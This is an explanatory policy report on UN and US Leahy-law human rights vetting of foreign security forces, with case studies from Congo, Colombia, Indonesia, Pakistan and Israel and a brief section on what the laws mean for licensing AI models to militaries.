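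The mission was much worse at checking what happened after approval. Its vetting staff were not present in every field location and relied on other UN personnel for information. They could easily confirm that officers had attended a course, but found it far harder to follow a criminal case against an officer or to learn whether soldiers had used UN fuel and bullets to protect civilians or to abuse them. The army also withheld plans and did not tell the mission when it rotated commanders, which could make an assessment impossible or out of date. If the army did not provide the necessary information, the mission could not approve the request.

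### Evidence from other missions

There is much less public evidence about later missions. *Strengthening a Rights-Based Approach to United Nations Peace Operations* (Hunt and Day, 2024) describes the research on what human rights work contributes to peace operations as very thin. It draws on existing studies, consultations with practitioners and Hunt and Day's own fieldwork in four African countries.

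One of Hunt and Day's examples is the G5 Sahel Joint Force, a regional force that fought armed groups in West Africa. It had its own human rights compliance framework, which covered vetting and reducing the risk of abuse. Hunt and Day judged that this framework and the HRDDP had helped to lower the risk that the UN would unintentionally enable abuses by its partners, but that experience in Mali and Congo showed even robust measures could not remove that risk. This is an informed judgement about risk, not a count of units refused or abuses prevented.

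The record in Somalia is even harder to assess because the UN's audit of the policy there is confidential. Bapt and colleagues found that use of the policy outside peacekeeping has been patchy. The policy therefore probably works best in a large mission with a dedicated vetting team, like the one in Congo.

### Clean hands, better conduct and safer civilians

The policy can keep the UN from contributing to abuses without making anyone safer. In 2015 the UN withheld troops and supplies from an operation led by generals it suspected of serious crimes. Whatever the army did next, this was an improvement on 2009, when the UN fed and armed soldiers who went on to kill civilians. The result is less certain for smaller requests, because the mission often could not trace its fuel and ammunition after handing them over.

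Evidence that the army changed its conduct is weaker and mostly local. UN officials told Levine-Spound that some commanders curbed abuses or rotated problem troops after a call from the mission. One commander, angry at losing support over subordinates' behaviour, began to act on their violations after a UN official explained the rule. These accounts are plausible, but they come from staff who ran or worked with the policy, and mission officials also commented on a draft of the study. The study did not compare abuses before and after vetting, or between units with and without conditional support.

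Some apparent compliance may also have been substitution, because the mission sometimes worked with Congolese commanders to replace a unit in a request so that the request would pass. The rejected unit received no UN supplies for that operation, but it could still have been abusing people in the next district. When Levine-Spound wrote, the Congolese army and police were still regularly responsible for more than half of the country's human rights violations each month, so a decade of vetting had not reformed the security forces as a whole. That does not prove the policy failed, because the UN supported only some units and nobody knows what the others would have done without the policy.

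The policy's effect on civilian safety is the hardest result to establish. Civilians often told Levine-Spound's organisation that closer cooperation between the mission and the army reduced abuses against them. One humanitarian worker said violations tended to fall where the army had a legal adviser. But peacekeepers may have restrained soldiers just by being nearby, whether or not their support came with conditions. The civilians' accounts support working closely with an army, but provide little evidence about the effect of refusing to.

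### Whether withdrawal gives up influence

Critics of cutting off support argue that a supplier that leaves can no longer restrain anyone. Some UN staff in Congo made this complaint about the UN's Human Rights Due Diligence Policy (HRDDP). One civilian official said the mission's soldiers had orders to build a good relationship with the army but were too often "blocked with HRDDP". Some Congolese soldiers thought the UN cared more about recording abuses than about stopping militias.

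Many civilians in the Beni area, where the ADF was carrying out massacres, wanted the mission to fight alongside the army. Several thought it stayed out of army operations because it was unwilling to protect them. In October 2019 protesters attacked several UN bases, angry that the mission had not prevented the killings. Levine-Spound cautioned that people often blamed the HRDDP for decisions that had other causes. Sometimes the army had not asked for help, and sometimes the mission gave help that people did not see, such as fuel or medical evacuation. Still, a supplier that refuses support can lose the trust of the people it means to protect, even when the refusal is justified.

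Staying close to an army does not guarantee influence over it. In 2009 the UN had about as much access to the Congolese army's Kimia II operation as an outside supplier could expect. It helped plan the operation and transported the troops, yet it did not prevent the killings, and the government misled it about who the deputy commander was. The army had little reason to listen to the UN without a credible threat that it would leave.

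Withdrawing support need not end contact with the army. The 2015 cut-off applied to only one operation, so the mission kept working with the army elsewhere and could still raise abuses with its commanders. The local cases from 2019 and 2020 suggest that conditions worked best when an officer wanted specific help, such as transport or fuel, and had the authority to meet the condition. To meet the demand to remove two generals, by contrast, the president would have had to give up control over senior appointments in return for help with an offensive that the army was prepared to fight alone.

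## How Leahy vetting works

Unlike the UN policy, the Leahy laws base a unit's eligibility for aid on whether it has already committed a gross violation of human rights. One violation is enough to disqualify the unit, and officials do not have to link it to American aid. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2025), eleven senators stressed that a unit loses its aid whether or not it used American weapons.

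Patrick Leahy, then a senator from Vermont, sponsored both laws in the late 1990s. A 1974 law already barred security assistance to any country with a "consistent pattern" of gross violations, but officials had rarely if ever invoked it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Leahy Law" Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance* (2014). The newer laws were probably easier to use because cutting off one battalion does much less diplomatic damage than cutting off a whole ally. The Department of Defense version covered only training until Congress widened it in 2014, so it did not stop the department from equipping a unit that it could not train.

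### The two statutes

The State Department's Leahy statute is 22 U.S.C. 2378d, which FindLaw reproduces in full. The Defense Department's is 10 U.S.C. 362, which GovInfo publishes.

| | State Department | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| What it bars | Assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act or the Arms Export Control Act | Training, equipment or other assistance paid for with the department's funds |
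| Trigger | The Secretary of State has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation | The Secretary of Defense has such information, after fully considering what the State Department knows |
| How a unit becomes eligible again | Its government "is taking effective steps" to bring those responsible to justice | Its government "has taken all necessary corrective steps" |
| Emergency exception | None | Disaster relief, and humanitarian or national security emergencies |
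| Waiver | None | "Extraordinary circumstances", after consulting the Secretary of State |
| Reports to Congress | When the Secretary uses the exception | Within 15 days of using an exception or waiver |
| Publishing barred units | Required, with a national security exception | Not required |

The Secretary of Defense can therefore lawfully help a unit that the department believes has tortured people. The Secretary must report to Congress afterwards, describing the violation, the circumstances, the aid and the forces involved. The Secretary of State has no such power. Congress can also exempt a programme by authorising it "notwithstanding" other laws, and as of 2014 it had done so for some counternarcotics and counterterrorism money. The State Department generally vetted those recipients anyway, as a matter of policy.

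### How officials read the terms

The legal definition of a gross violation includes torture, cruel or degrading treatment, prolonged detention without charge, enforced disappearance and other flagrant denials of life, liberty or personal security. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. They can assess other acts too, but a unit that holds people for years without trial is less likely to fail vetting than the definition suggests.

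Credible information is a low standard. Until 2011 the State Department's statute required credible "evidence". Congress changed the word to make clear that officials did not need evidence admissible in a US court. Later spending laws, up to at least fiscal year 2024, defined credible information for the State Department as information that "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred". They also barred officials from judging credibility solely by whether the source had criticised US policy. This protects reports from campaign groups, which often criticise governments that the US arms.

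Neither statute defines "unit". If soldiers from one company kill a prisoner, officials have to decide whether the violation counts against the company, its battalion or the whole brigade. A narrow reading lets soldiers who had nothing to do with the killing keep receiving aid, but it can also let the commanders who ordered it avoid the restriction. The term "security forces" is clearer. Officials generally apply it to any body that a state authorises to use force, including by searching, detaining or arresting people. That covers most armies and police forces, but might not cover a civilian agency that only analyses intercepted messages.

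Remediation is the process by which a barred unit becomes eligible again. The State Department's test requires the government to be taking steps to bring the people responsible to justice, so an army could not clear a battalion just by moving a suspected colonel to another post. But the steps need only be under way, so a government might pass the test by opening a prosecution that it later drops. The Department of Defense's test sounds more complete because the government must have taken "all" the necessary steps, but it does not mention justice, so dismissals and retraining might satisfy it. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2014 that neither law defined its test.

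Violations do not expire under either statute. A unit that tortured prisoners stays barred from aid, even if the officers in charge have since retired, until its government satisfies the test or, for Department of Defense aid, the secretary uses an exception or waiver.

### From the embassy to a decision

Suppose a US embassy wants to send a foreign police captain on a course the State Department pays for. Embassy staff need to know the captain's identity and unit. They then run consular, political, security and human rights checks, and assess whether any damaging reports they find are credible.

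In most cases the file then goes to Washington for a second review. The State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor has traditionally overseen this work. The statute requires the State Department to regularly ask the Department of Defense, the CIA and other agencies for information about gross violations, and to keep what it learns. Since 2010 the State Department has handled cases in a database called INVEST (International Vetting and Security Tracking), so that reviewers do not have to start over when the same police unit comes up again.

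If the review finds credible information that the captain's unit committed a gross violation, the captain cannot take the course, even if nobody accuses the captain personally. The department must vet both the person and the unit. Otherwise a barred unit could obtain American training by nominating only officers with clean records, who would bring their new skills back to the unit. If a report of abuse does not name the unit responsible, the department must try to identify it.

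Officials sometimes refuse aid as a matter of policy, over corruption or lesser abuses, when the law does not require it. But the procedure has no equivalent of the UN's medium rating, under which a force can receive help if it accepts conditions. A unit is eligible under the statutes if there is no credible information against it, whatever officials expect it to do next. Such information may be missing because the unit has a clean record or because it operates where no journalist or investigator can go.

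The State Department vetted about 160,000 people and units in fiscal year 2012. The most recent figure is tens of thousands of requests a year, from a June 2025 Just Security article by former State Department officials Scott Busby and Charles Blaha, *How the Proposed State Department Reorganization Guts U.S. Human Rights Diplomacy*. One request may cover several people, so the two figures do not prove that vetting declined.

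Congress set aside $20 million for human rights vetting in fiscal year 2024. If the number of cases was still 160,000, that came to $125 per case, though the money may not cover all embassy staff time. That is enough to pay for a search of existing records, but not for someone to visit a barracks and interview former detainees.

### When nobody knows which unit will receive the aid

The procedure works for a police captain because the embassy has a name and a unit to check. It fails when the United States gives a defence ministry ammunition to distribute later. This is called non-traceable assistance, and for years it was an obvious gap in the law.

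Congress amended the State Department's statute in 2022 to deal with non-traceable assistance, building on provisions in earlier spending laws. The Secretary of State must now regularly give the recipient government, and Congress, a list of the units that may not receive American aid. From 31 December 2022, the government can receive such assistance only if it has agreed in writing to respect the ban. If the government then withholds aid from a listed unit, the secretary must inform Congress and, as far as practicable, help the government bring the offenders to justice.

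The United States has signed agreements with many governments. The change matters most for countries, such as Egypt, Israel and Ukraine, that receive Foreign Military Financing, which is US money for buying military equipment and services.

Officials usually check a unit because someone has proposed to help it. With non-traceable assistance, they instead have to look for abusive units across an entire army, and any unit they have not yet examined can keep receiving supplies. *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers* (McBrien, 2026) describes a State Department report that found a backlog of more than 12 years for Israel, which has a separate procedure.

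The agreement also makes the recipient government responsible for enforcing the ban on its own forces. The amendment does not require American officials to inspect depots or trace deliveries. In September 2025, the State Department's inspector general issued a classified report on how the department was carrying out the new rules.

### Telling governments and the public

An army can correct a problem only if it knows what the problem is, as the UN's dispute with Congo over the two generals showed. The State Department's statute used to require the secretary to tell a foreign government promptly why the United States was withholding aid from a unit. The current text has no such general duty. Its "Duty to inform" section now covers the list of barred units for non-traceable assistance and the reports to Congress. American diplomats can still explain a refusal, and often have good reason to.

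The State Department must publish the names of barred units unless the secretary decides, case by case, that disclosure would not be in the national security interest. The secretary must then give Congress a detailed justification, which may be classified. Publishing a unit's name warns other donors and private suppliers about the unit and puts pressure on its government.

### What the laws do not cover

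The largest gap is for American weapons that foreign governments buy with their own money. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials interpret "assistance" to mean help paid for with money that Congress has appropriated. Under that interpretation, the Leahy laws do not apply to these purchases, whether they are made through the US government (foreign military sales) or directly from a company (direct commercial sales). The service listed foreign military sales among the covered programmes in a 2014 paper, but wrote in a 2025 paper that officials do not apply the laws to them.

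The interpretation has some logic, since the laws grew out of conditions on spending. But it lets an army that can afford its own equipment avoid a check that poorer armies must pass, even though an abusive brigade's rifles are just as dangerous to civilians whoever paid for them.

Government assistance also falls outside the Leahy laws if it comes from neither the Department of Defense nor the two acts named in the State Department's statute. Officials may also interpret some of the Department of Defense's own powers to support foreign forces as exempt. Congress has closed this gap for certain programmes by naming them, including a large one for training and equipping foreign forces. For two programmes that support partner forces in counterterrorism and irregular warfare, it added some human rights requirements but did not specify that the Leahy law applied.

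Leahy vetting can also miss abuses that are especially relevant to AI. The four acts that officials mainly look for do not include mass surveillance of journalists or careless airstrikes that kill civilians, although officials could in principle treat some unlawful attacks as extrajudicial killings. A force could misuse a model in both ways and remain eligible for aid. Separate provisions restrict some aid to units that use excessive force against peaceful protesters, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how officials apply them.

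### What this means for an AI licence

Because the laws follow American money, the same model can reach the same battalion with or without a Leahy check.

Officials interpret both Leahy laws as not applying when a foreign army uses its own money to buy a licence from an AI developer. On this reading, the army could give accounts to a battalion with a well-documented record of torture without breaching either law. Export controls or the developer's policy might still prevent the sale, but the developer could not assume that the US government had vetted the user.

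If the army pays with Foreign Military Financing, the State Department's statute applies. How well it works would depend on how the licence is written. An embassy could vet a licence for 200 named analysts in one intelligence battalion in the normal way. But if the defence ministry received a national licence and handed out the accounts itself, the aid would be non-traceable, and the ministry would only have to promise to exclude the units on the list. A developer that ran the model on its own servers could make that promise much easier to check by tying every account to a unit, but it could not do this if the ministry downloaded the weights.

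If the Pentagon buys the licence for American forces, neither Leahy law applies, because both cover only foreign units. An American unit implicated in torture would not lose access to the model under these laws. If the Pentagon used its funds to give a foreign unit access, that would probably count as "equipment, or other assistance". The Pentagon would then have to vet the unit, unless the Pentagon was acting under one of the powers that officials treat as exempt. The developer might never learn that the foreign unit had access.

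### Vetting since the 2025 reorganisation

In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the State Department and closed most offices of the human rights bureau, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026). Rubio had accused the bureau of serving left-wing activists and of trying to turn hatred of Israel into policies such as arms embargoes.

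The plan split the staff of the office that ran Leahy vetting between a new office for sanctions and reports and another that oversees foreign aid. Before the changes took effect, Busby and Blaha wrote in Just Security that it was unclear which of the two would take over the vetting. They were more worried about Rubio's plan to abolish the bureau's regional offices, which tracked abuses by particular armies. They argued that embassies and country desks have to stay on good terms with foreign militaries and are often reluctant to pursue reports against them. Both had spent years in the bureau and could be expected to defend it, but the conflict of interest they described is real. UN agencies have the same conflict when they assess forces they want to support.

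Congress again set aside $20 million for human rights vetting in fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*. The law, passed in February 2026, also gave the State Department 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had changed the staff and procedures for vetting. In July the Congressional Research Service mentioned this requirement but no reply to it, and did not identify the office now in charge.

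The department has also removed the Human Rights Reporting Gateway, a website it opened in 2022 where anyone could report gross violations by foreign forces. The site helped the department meet its legal duty to make such reporting easier for people outside the US government. It was the only public channel of its kind, according to K24 Digital's *US axes website for reporting human rights abuses by US-armed foreign forces*.

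In August 2025 the campaign group DAWN announced that the department had shut the site without explanation (DAWN's *United States* (2025)). Blaha, who had helped develop the gateway and was by then an adviser to DAWN, said the department would lose information it would not otherwise receive. DAWN was not neutral, because it was supporting a lawsuit against the department, but The World's *US shuts down website used to report abuses committed with American arms* (2025) also reported the closure.

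The reorganisation did not repeal the statutes, and officials must still vet units before helping them. But they probably know less about those units than they did in 2024. The law bars a unit only when the government has credible information against it, so an abusive unit can pass more easily when officials receive fewer reports. Nobody has published figures showing whether officials have rejected fewer units since the changes.

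## Leahy cut-offs in Colombia, Indonesia and Pakistan

American officials rarely refused anyone even before the 2025 changes. In *The Leahy Law*, the law's sponsor, Leahy (2014), put into the Congressional Record testimony by Stephen Rickard, a former State Department official who supported the law. Rickard cited department figures showing that from 2011 to 2013 officials vetted about 530,000 foreign units and individuals, approved at least 90 per cent promptly and barred 2,516, or roughly one in 210.

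*Improving Implementation of the Department of Defense Leahy Law* (McNerney, Blank and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study for the Pentagon, found a similar pattern in the vetting database for 2011 to 2015. Officials approved almost 90 per cent of cases, rejected 0.3 per cent and suspended or cancelled about 9 per cent. They suspended a case when they could not agree whether damaging information was credible, and cancelled one for administrative reasons, such as missing details. An officer whose case is suspended misses the course just as a rejected one does, so the share that lost aid over human rights was probably higher than 0.3 per cent, though well below 10 per cent.

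Barred units rarely seem to have become eligible again. Rickard said some had but gave no number. Many officials whom McNerney and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start remediation because they found it daunting.

As in Congo, a low refusal rate does not show how careful the vetting was. Older audits by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, show that embassies sometimes did not vet at all. GAO's *Southeast Asia* (2005) found no evidence that officials had vetted about 6,900 police trainees from Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand between 2001 and 2004. GAO's *Security Assistance* (2006) found no files for about 438 trainees from Morocco and Tunisia, and estimated that 27 per cent of the 468 existing files contained no evidence of vetting. GAO did not check whether the North African trainees had committed abuses. Both audits predate the INVEST database, so they are weak evidence about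 later practice.

### Colombia's false positives

Colombian soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". In the best-known case, young men from Soacha, a poor suburb of Bogotá, left home for promised jobs. Within three days the army had presented them as combat deaths in cities more than 300 miles away.

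The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, has documented 7,961 named victims between 1990 and 2016, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). Its count in 2021 was 6,402, according to El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026). The judges have established the circumstances of 2,702 killings between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. They concluded that from 2005 the army had a de facto policy of judging success mainly by the number of enemies killed.

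The United States was giving the army large amounts of aid in the same years, and the State Department said it applied the Leahy law more rigorously in Colombia than anywhere else. *Military Assistance and Human Rights* (2010), a study by the US peace group Fellowship of Reconciliation, tested that claim by comparing 3,014 reported killings since 2002 with lists of more than 500 units that the United States had assisted since 2000.

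Cut-offs could come late, as with the 11th Brigade in northern Colombia. The United States began assisting the brigade's command and six of its battalions in 2005, although witnesses had already linked the brigade to killings. Reported army killings in its area rose from 22 that year to 49 in 2006 and 101 in 2007. American officials suspended the aid only in 2008, after Colombian authorities arrested a battalion commander and six soldiers for working with a drug-trafficking militia. Reported killings in the area then fell to 14 in 2008 and three in 2009.

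The embassy also suspended two battalions of the Ninth Brigade in 2008 but continued to support the brigade's command. It left the Codazzi engineering battalion on the approved list until at least 2010, despite reports of ten killings by its soldiers in 2007 and ten more in 2008. Witnesses or the army named the responsible unit in 147 killings in 2008. In more than 79 per cent of those cases, American officials later approved the unit for aid.

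The Fellowship of Reconciliation campaigns against military aid, and it relied on reports of killings, few of which had reached a court. It also treated an open investigation as credible evidence, which some embassy staff did not. But later findings by Colombian judges make it hard to argue that most of the reports were guerrilla propaganda, as some Colombian and American officers had claimed.

One reason for the failure was that reports on 1,927 of the 3,014 killings identified no perpetrator below the level of the army. The study proposed assigning killings to brigades by location instead, because 79.5 per cent of the killings with a known brigade took place in that brigade's own territory. This would have been a reasonable basis for withholding aid while officials investigated, but it would have blamed the wrong brigade about one time in five.

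### Did American aid lead to more killings?

The Fellowship of Reconciliation then looked at the 16 largest year-to-year increases in aid to units in any brigade's area. Reported killings rose by an average of 56 per cent from the two years before each increase to the two years during and after it. Where aid fell most, killings also fell by an average of 56 per cent.

These figures don't show that the aid caused the killings. The United States may have sent more aid to places where the war was already getting worse. National trends could also explain much of the result, since killings rose across the country until 2007 and then fell sharply. In all seven areas where killings fell after an increase in aid, the fall came in 2008 or 2009. The Sixth Brigade's area had the opposite pattern from most others, with killings rising when American aid stopped in 2006 and 2007, then falling to zero by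 2009 after the aid resumed. The study discussed several other explanations, including population growth and larger brigades, and acknowledged that it could not establish the cause.

A 2014 follow-up study, *The Rise and Fall of "False Positive" Killings in Colombia*, covered more than 5,700 killings between 2000 and 2010. According to Colombia Reports, it found a correlation between killings and brigades that received a medium level of American aid. This makes it less likely that aid by itself led soldiers to kill civilians, since the brigades with the most aid should then have killed the most. Closer American supervision might have restrained the brigades with the most aid, or they might have differed in other ways.

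*Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, by the economists Dube and Naidu, is a more serious attempt to isolate cause. It covers 936 Colombian municipalities, 32 of them with long-standing military bases, from 1988 to 2005, and tests whether violence rose more in those 32 when American aid to Colombia increased. This comparison controls for fixed differences between municipalities and for nationwide changes in a given year.

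The United States might still have raised aid because violence near the bases was growing, so Dube and Naidu used changes in American military aid outside Latin America to predict aid to Colombia. Aid to those other regions rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, for reasons unrelated to any Colombian town. In their main estimate, a 1 per cent increase in aid led to about 1.5 per cent more attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups in municipalities with bases, relative to those without. Guerrilla attacks did not change significantly. Dube and Naidu attributed the increase in paramilitary attacks to army brigades sharing weapons, intelligence or other resources with the paramilitaries.

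This is better evidence that aid caused harm, though mostly a different kind of harm, since the study measured paramilitary attacks rather than false positives. Its data end before the worst years of army killings, and it had no figures for how much aid each base received. It also tested the effect of giving aid, not of barring a unit. The findings still suggest a gap in the Leahy laws, because a brigade whose own soldiers have killed nobody might pass vetting and then give its supplies to a militia that has killed people. Dube and Naidu also reported that the Colombian military had evaded vetting by moving accused soldiers between brigades and by forming new brigades, which the State Department then approved.

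### Colombian prosecutions came late

Colombian courts had convicted someone in only about 1.5 per cent of the reported killings that the State Department had reviewed by 2010. Human Rights Watch (2015) found that military authorities often failed to cooperate with prosecutors. Four of the six officers with the most killings under their brigade command later led the army, according to Lindsay-Poland, who led the 2014 study.

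The peace court has gone much further. In November 2026 it named ten retired generals among those most responsible for the killings, including two former army commanders, Mario Montoya and Óscar González Peña. Three of the ten, including both commanders, have refused to accept responsibility and now face adversarial proceedings. The previous month the court sentenced a former battalion commander to six years and three months in custody, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026). But these cases came almost two decades after the peak of the killings, through a court created by a peace deal. They may now slow because Colombia's new government has cut the court's budget by a fifth (Bermúdez Liévano, 2026, *How two brothers who disagree with JEP trimmed its budget*).

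### Indonesia: a long ban on one unit

The Pentagon stopped training Kopassus, the Indonesian army's special forces, in 1998, and the United States kept the unit out of its training programmes for more than a decade. Kopassus soldiers had committed abuses in East Timor, Aceh and Papua, and had kidnapped democracy activists in 1997 and 1998. The United States cut military ties with Indonesia more broadly after the violence in East Timor in 1999. It restored most of them by 2005, but still excluded Kopassus.

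Indonesia did prosecute some soldiers. A military court convicted eleven Kopassus members over the kidnappings in 1999, and another convicted seven in 2003 over the death of the Papuan leader Theys Eluay. The sentences were short, at most three and a half years. The army discharged the unit's former commander, Prabowo Subianto, in 1998, but no court tried him, and he became president in 2024.

In July 2010 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced that the US would gradually resume limited work with Kopassus, citing reforms in the Indonesian military. The ban may have encouraged those reforms, but Indonesia's transition to democracy after 1998 would have put pressure on the army to reform anyway. The relaxation did not require Indonesia to try senior commanders for the older crimes. In 2013 Kopassus soldiers broke into a prison near Yogyakarta and shot four detainees dead. A military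 court jailed the killers, an improvement on the impunity of the 1990s, but the unit still had members willing to murder prisoners.

American support for other Indonesian forces continued during the ban on the army unit. GAO counted $47.5 million for Indonesia's security forces between 2001 and 2004. About 4,000 of the unvetted police trainees were Indonesian, and 32 of them came from a police special forces unit that the State Department had previously barred over its abuses.

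### Pakistan: a few units and a larger offer

In autumn 2010 a video appeared online that seemed to show Pakistani soldiers shooting six bound and blindfolded young men in the Swat valley, where the army had been fighting the Taliban. The army first dismissed the footage as fake, but its chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, then ordered an inquiry.

That October, American officials said they would refuse to train or equip about half a dozen Pakistani army units over killings of prisoners and civilians. The same week, the United States offered Pakistan a new military aid package worth $2 billion over several years. The penalty applied to the suspected units, as the Leahy laws provide, but it was very small compared with the aid offered to the rest of the army.

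The cut-off was also narrow compared with the reported abuses. A few months before the video appeared, Fellowship of Reconciliation noted that human rights groups and the New York Times had reported 300 to 400 extrajudicial killings by the army in 2009. The group also objected that the Pentagon could reimburse Pakistan for military operations without Leahy vetting.

The Pakistani army appears never to have announced a conviction over the video, and there is no clear public record of whether or when the barred units became eligible again. The State Department generally does not publicise decisions to suspend a unit, according to Open Society Foundations' *What the Leahy Law Means for Human Rights*. That may make it easier to keep working with an ally, but it also means that soldiers in other battalions may never learn that the killings led to a suspension.

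### Deterrence and prosecution

Supporters of the Leahy laws argue that the threat of losing aid deters abuse and gives reformers inside a government an argument for prosecuting offenders. Colombia offers some support for this. WOLA, a Latin America research and advocacy group, says that American pressure helped hold at least some officers responsible, and that greater accountability then improved the army's conduct. It attributes much of this to human rights conditions on aid. Those conditions included a separate rule that made part of the aid depend on the State Department certifying Colombia's progress, so the improvement can't be attributed to the unit bans alone.

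The threat of a cut-off was weak during the worst years. William Wood, the US ambassador from 2003 to 2007, reportedly did not suspend aid to any unit while the killings were approaching their peak. The department never refused the certification in the end. Killings fell steeply after the Soacha scandal in late 2008, when President Álvaro Uribe dismissed 27 soldiers, including three generals. The embassy suspended aid to several units around the same time. The dismissals probably mattered more, because they threatened officers' careers across the whole army, but nobody can separate the two effects with the available data.

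The Leahy law has a poor record on prosecutions in all three countries. Colombia's Sixth Brigade comes closest to a success, because American aid to its command resumed after a court convicted soldiers of a 2004 massacre. But Fellowship of Reconciliation considered the renewed aid unlawful because the army had reportedly killed 124 civilians in the brigade's area since 2002. Rickard answered this kind of complaint by saying that a government's refusal to punish murderers is a poor reason to arm them. That is a good argument for the ban even where the army's conduct does not change.

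### Delays and other suppliers

Military critics have complained more about speed and lost influence. Admiral William McRaven, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that vetting was too slow and stopped the United States from training forces it needed, such as those fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. Open Society Foundations reported that the average check took ten days. Most embassy staff told McNerney and colleagues that timing was not a significant problem, though some had faced serious delays. Wood said vetting had delayed aid in Colombia by as much as six months. The complaint about speed seems fair for difficult cases, which are also the cases where a quick answer is most likely to be wrong. More staff would have helped, since the State Department's human rights bureau had only $2.75 million in 2014 to vet $15 billion of assistance.

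Indonesia offers some support for the fear that a barred partner will turn to other countries. Before Gates relaxed the ban, Indonesian officials reportedly hinted that Kopassus might seek closer ties with China. Indonesia also bought Russian fighter jets in 2003, but American restrictions on arms sales were much wider then. Pakistan was already a major buyer of Chinese arms before the Swat video, so the loss of aid to a few units is unlikely to have changed its choice of supplier.

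A report from the US military's Joint Special Operations University claimed that human rights conditions in the 1990s had angered Colombia's army and hindered the war effort. WOLA's *A U.S. military school’s report draws dangerous conclusions from inaccurate facts* replied that the Leahy law had very little aid to block when Congress passed it in 1997, and that Washington at first waived the broader conditions it introduced in 2000. Colombia's army remained a close American partner throughout the years when its soldiers killed the most civilians.

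## Leahy vetting of Israeli units

The United States appears never to have cut off aid to an Israeli unit under the Leahy laws, although it has cut off aid to some units in Colombia, Indonesia and Pakistan, which were also American partners. Israel has historically been the largest recipient of American security assistance, at about $3 billion a year. Much of this aid cannot be traced to specific units.

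The State Department has set up Leahy vetting forums for four countries that receive such aid: Ukraine, Jordan, Egypt and Israel. By February 2025 this process had identified 11 ineligible units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan and three in Egypt, according to GAO's *State Can Improve Response to Allegations of Civilians Harmed by U.S. Arms* (2025). GAO listed no ineligible Israeli units.

In 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, in effect accepted that five Israeli units had committed gross violations of human rights, so a lack of credible information doesn't explain the difference. All five remained eligible for US assistance because he decided that Israel had dealt with four of the cases and could have more time for the fifth.

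### How the forum works

The Israel Leahy Vetting Forum first met in 2020, after State Department bureaus and the US embassy in Jerusalem had spent months negotiating its procedures. The department has not published those procedures, but Charles Blaha, who directed its vetting office for seven and a half years, described them in a June 2024 Just Security article, *Israel and the Leahy Law*.

A case begins with a report that Israeli forces have committed a gross violation. Specialist staff do the early work online, then more senior officials meet in person. The State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which oversees arms transfers, led the creation of the forum and takes part in it, as does the human rights bureau. Israel National News, relaying a Washington Post report, also listed the Jerusalem embassy and the Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs as members. Both manage relations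 with Israel, so they have the conflict of interest that Busby and Blaha described.

The members must reach a consensus that a gross violation took place, so aid to Israel continues when they disagree. In the ordinary vetting used for most countries, disagreement tends to stop aid because a single objection can halt it.

The department must also formally ask Israel about the allegation before it can bar a unit. Drafting, clearing and delivering the written request takes weeks at best and often months, according to Blaha, and Israel often takes as long as three months to reply. The forum then meets in person again to discuss the answer. One round of questions can easily take half a year, and the unit stays eligible throughout.

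GAO found that the forums also determine whether American aid or weapons were involved, although the statute doesn't require this. In their November 2025 letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, published by Senator Van Hollen's office, the eleven senators wrote that the difficulty of tracing weapons should not delay these cases.

The Deputy Secretary of State, the department's second most senior official, makes the final decision, although Blinken made the 2024 decisions himself. Blaha's office vetted about 200,000 cases a year from around the world, and none of its decisions to bar a unit went higher than him.

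| | Ordinary vetting | Forums for Ukraine, Jordan and Egypt | Israel's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A proposal to help a particular unit or person | A report of abuse | A report of abuse |
| Who does the work | Embassy staff, usually with analysts in Washington | Specialists, informally and online | Specialists online, then senior officials in person |
| If officials disagree | One objection can halt aid | Working-level staff settle it | Members must reach a consensus |
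| Formal request to the foreign government | Not required | Not required | Required before a unit can be barred |
| Who decides | Working-level officials | Working-level officials | The Deputy Secretary of State |

Much of this comparison depends on Blaha, who now helps lead a lawsuit against the department. But the difference in procedure is well established. The department's own inspector general later found that Israel's forum involved higher-level officials and a longer process than reviews for other countries, as the Washington Post reported and the senators noted.

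It is harder to prove that officials demand stronger evidence against Israeli units. According to the department's training guidance, credible information "should be deserving of confidence as a basis for decision-making". Blaha wrote that the forum's standard was in practice "almost impossibly high", and that some members considered whether Israel's government would criticise a decision. Without the forum's records, outsiders can't check Blaha's account against individual cases.

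### The case of Netzah Yehuda

In January 2022, soldiers from Netzah Yehuda, an Israeli army battalion, detained Omar Assad, a 78-year-old Palestinian American, at a checkpoint in the West Bank. Blaha saw no apparent legal basis for the detention. The soldiers bound and gagged Assad and left him on the ground at a construction site. When they checked on him an hour later, he had died of a stress-induced heart attack.

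The Israeli military dismissed two officers and reprimanded a battalion commander. Two and a half years later, Israel had not charged any member of the battalion with a crime.

Netzah Yehuda was one of the five units that Blinken considered in 2024. He found that the other four had committed gross violations but that Israel had since taken adequate corrective action. All four cases were years old, and none came from Gaza. Two involved extrajudicial killings of Palestinians. The perpetrators of those killings served little or no time in custody, and one received three months of community service. Blaha wrote that working-level staff would have rejected such a claim of remediation from any other country.

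Israel had not yet done enough to remediate the Netzah Yehuda battalion, but Blinken kept it eligible for US assistance while the State Department worked with Israel "on identifying a path to effective remediation for this unit".

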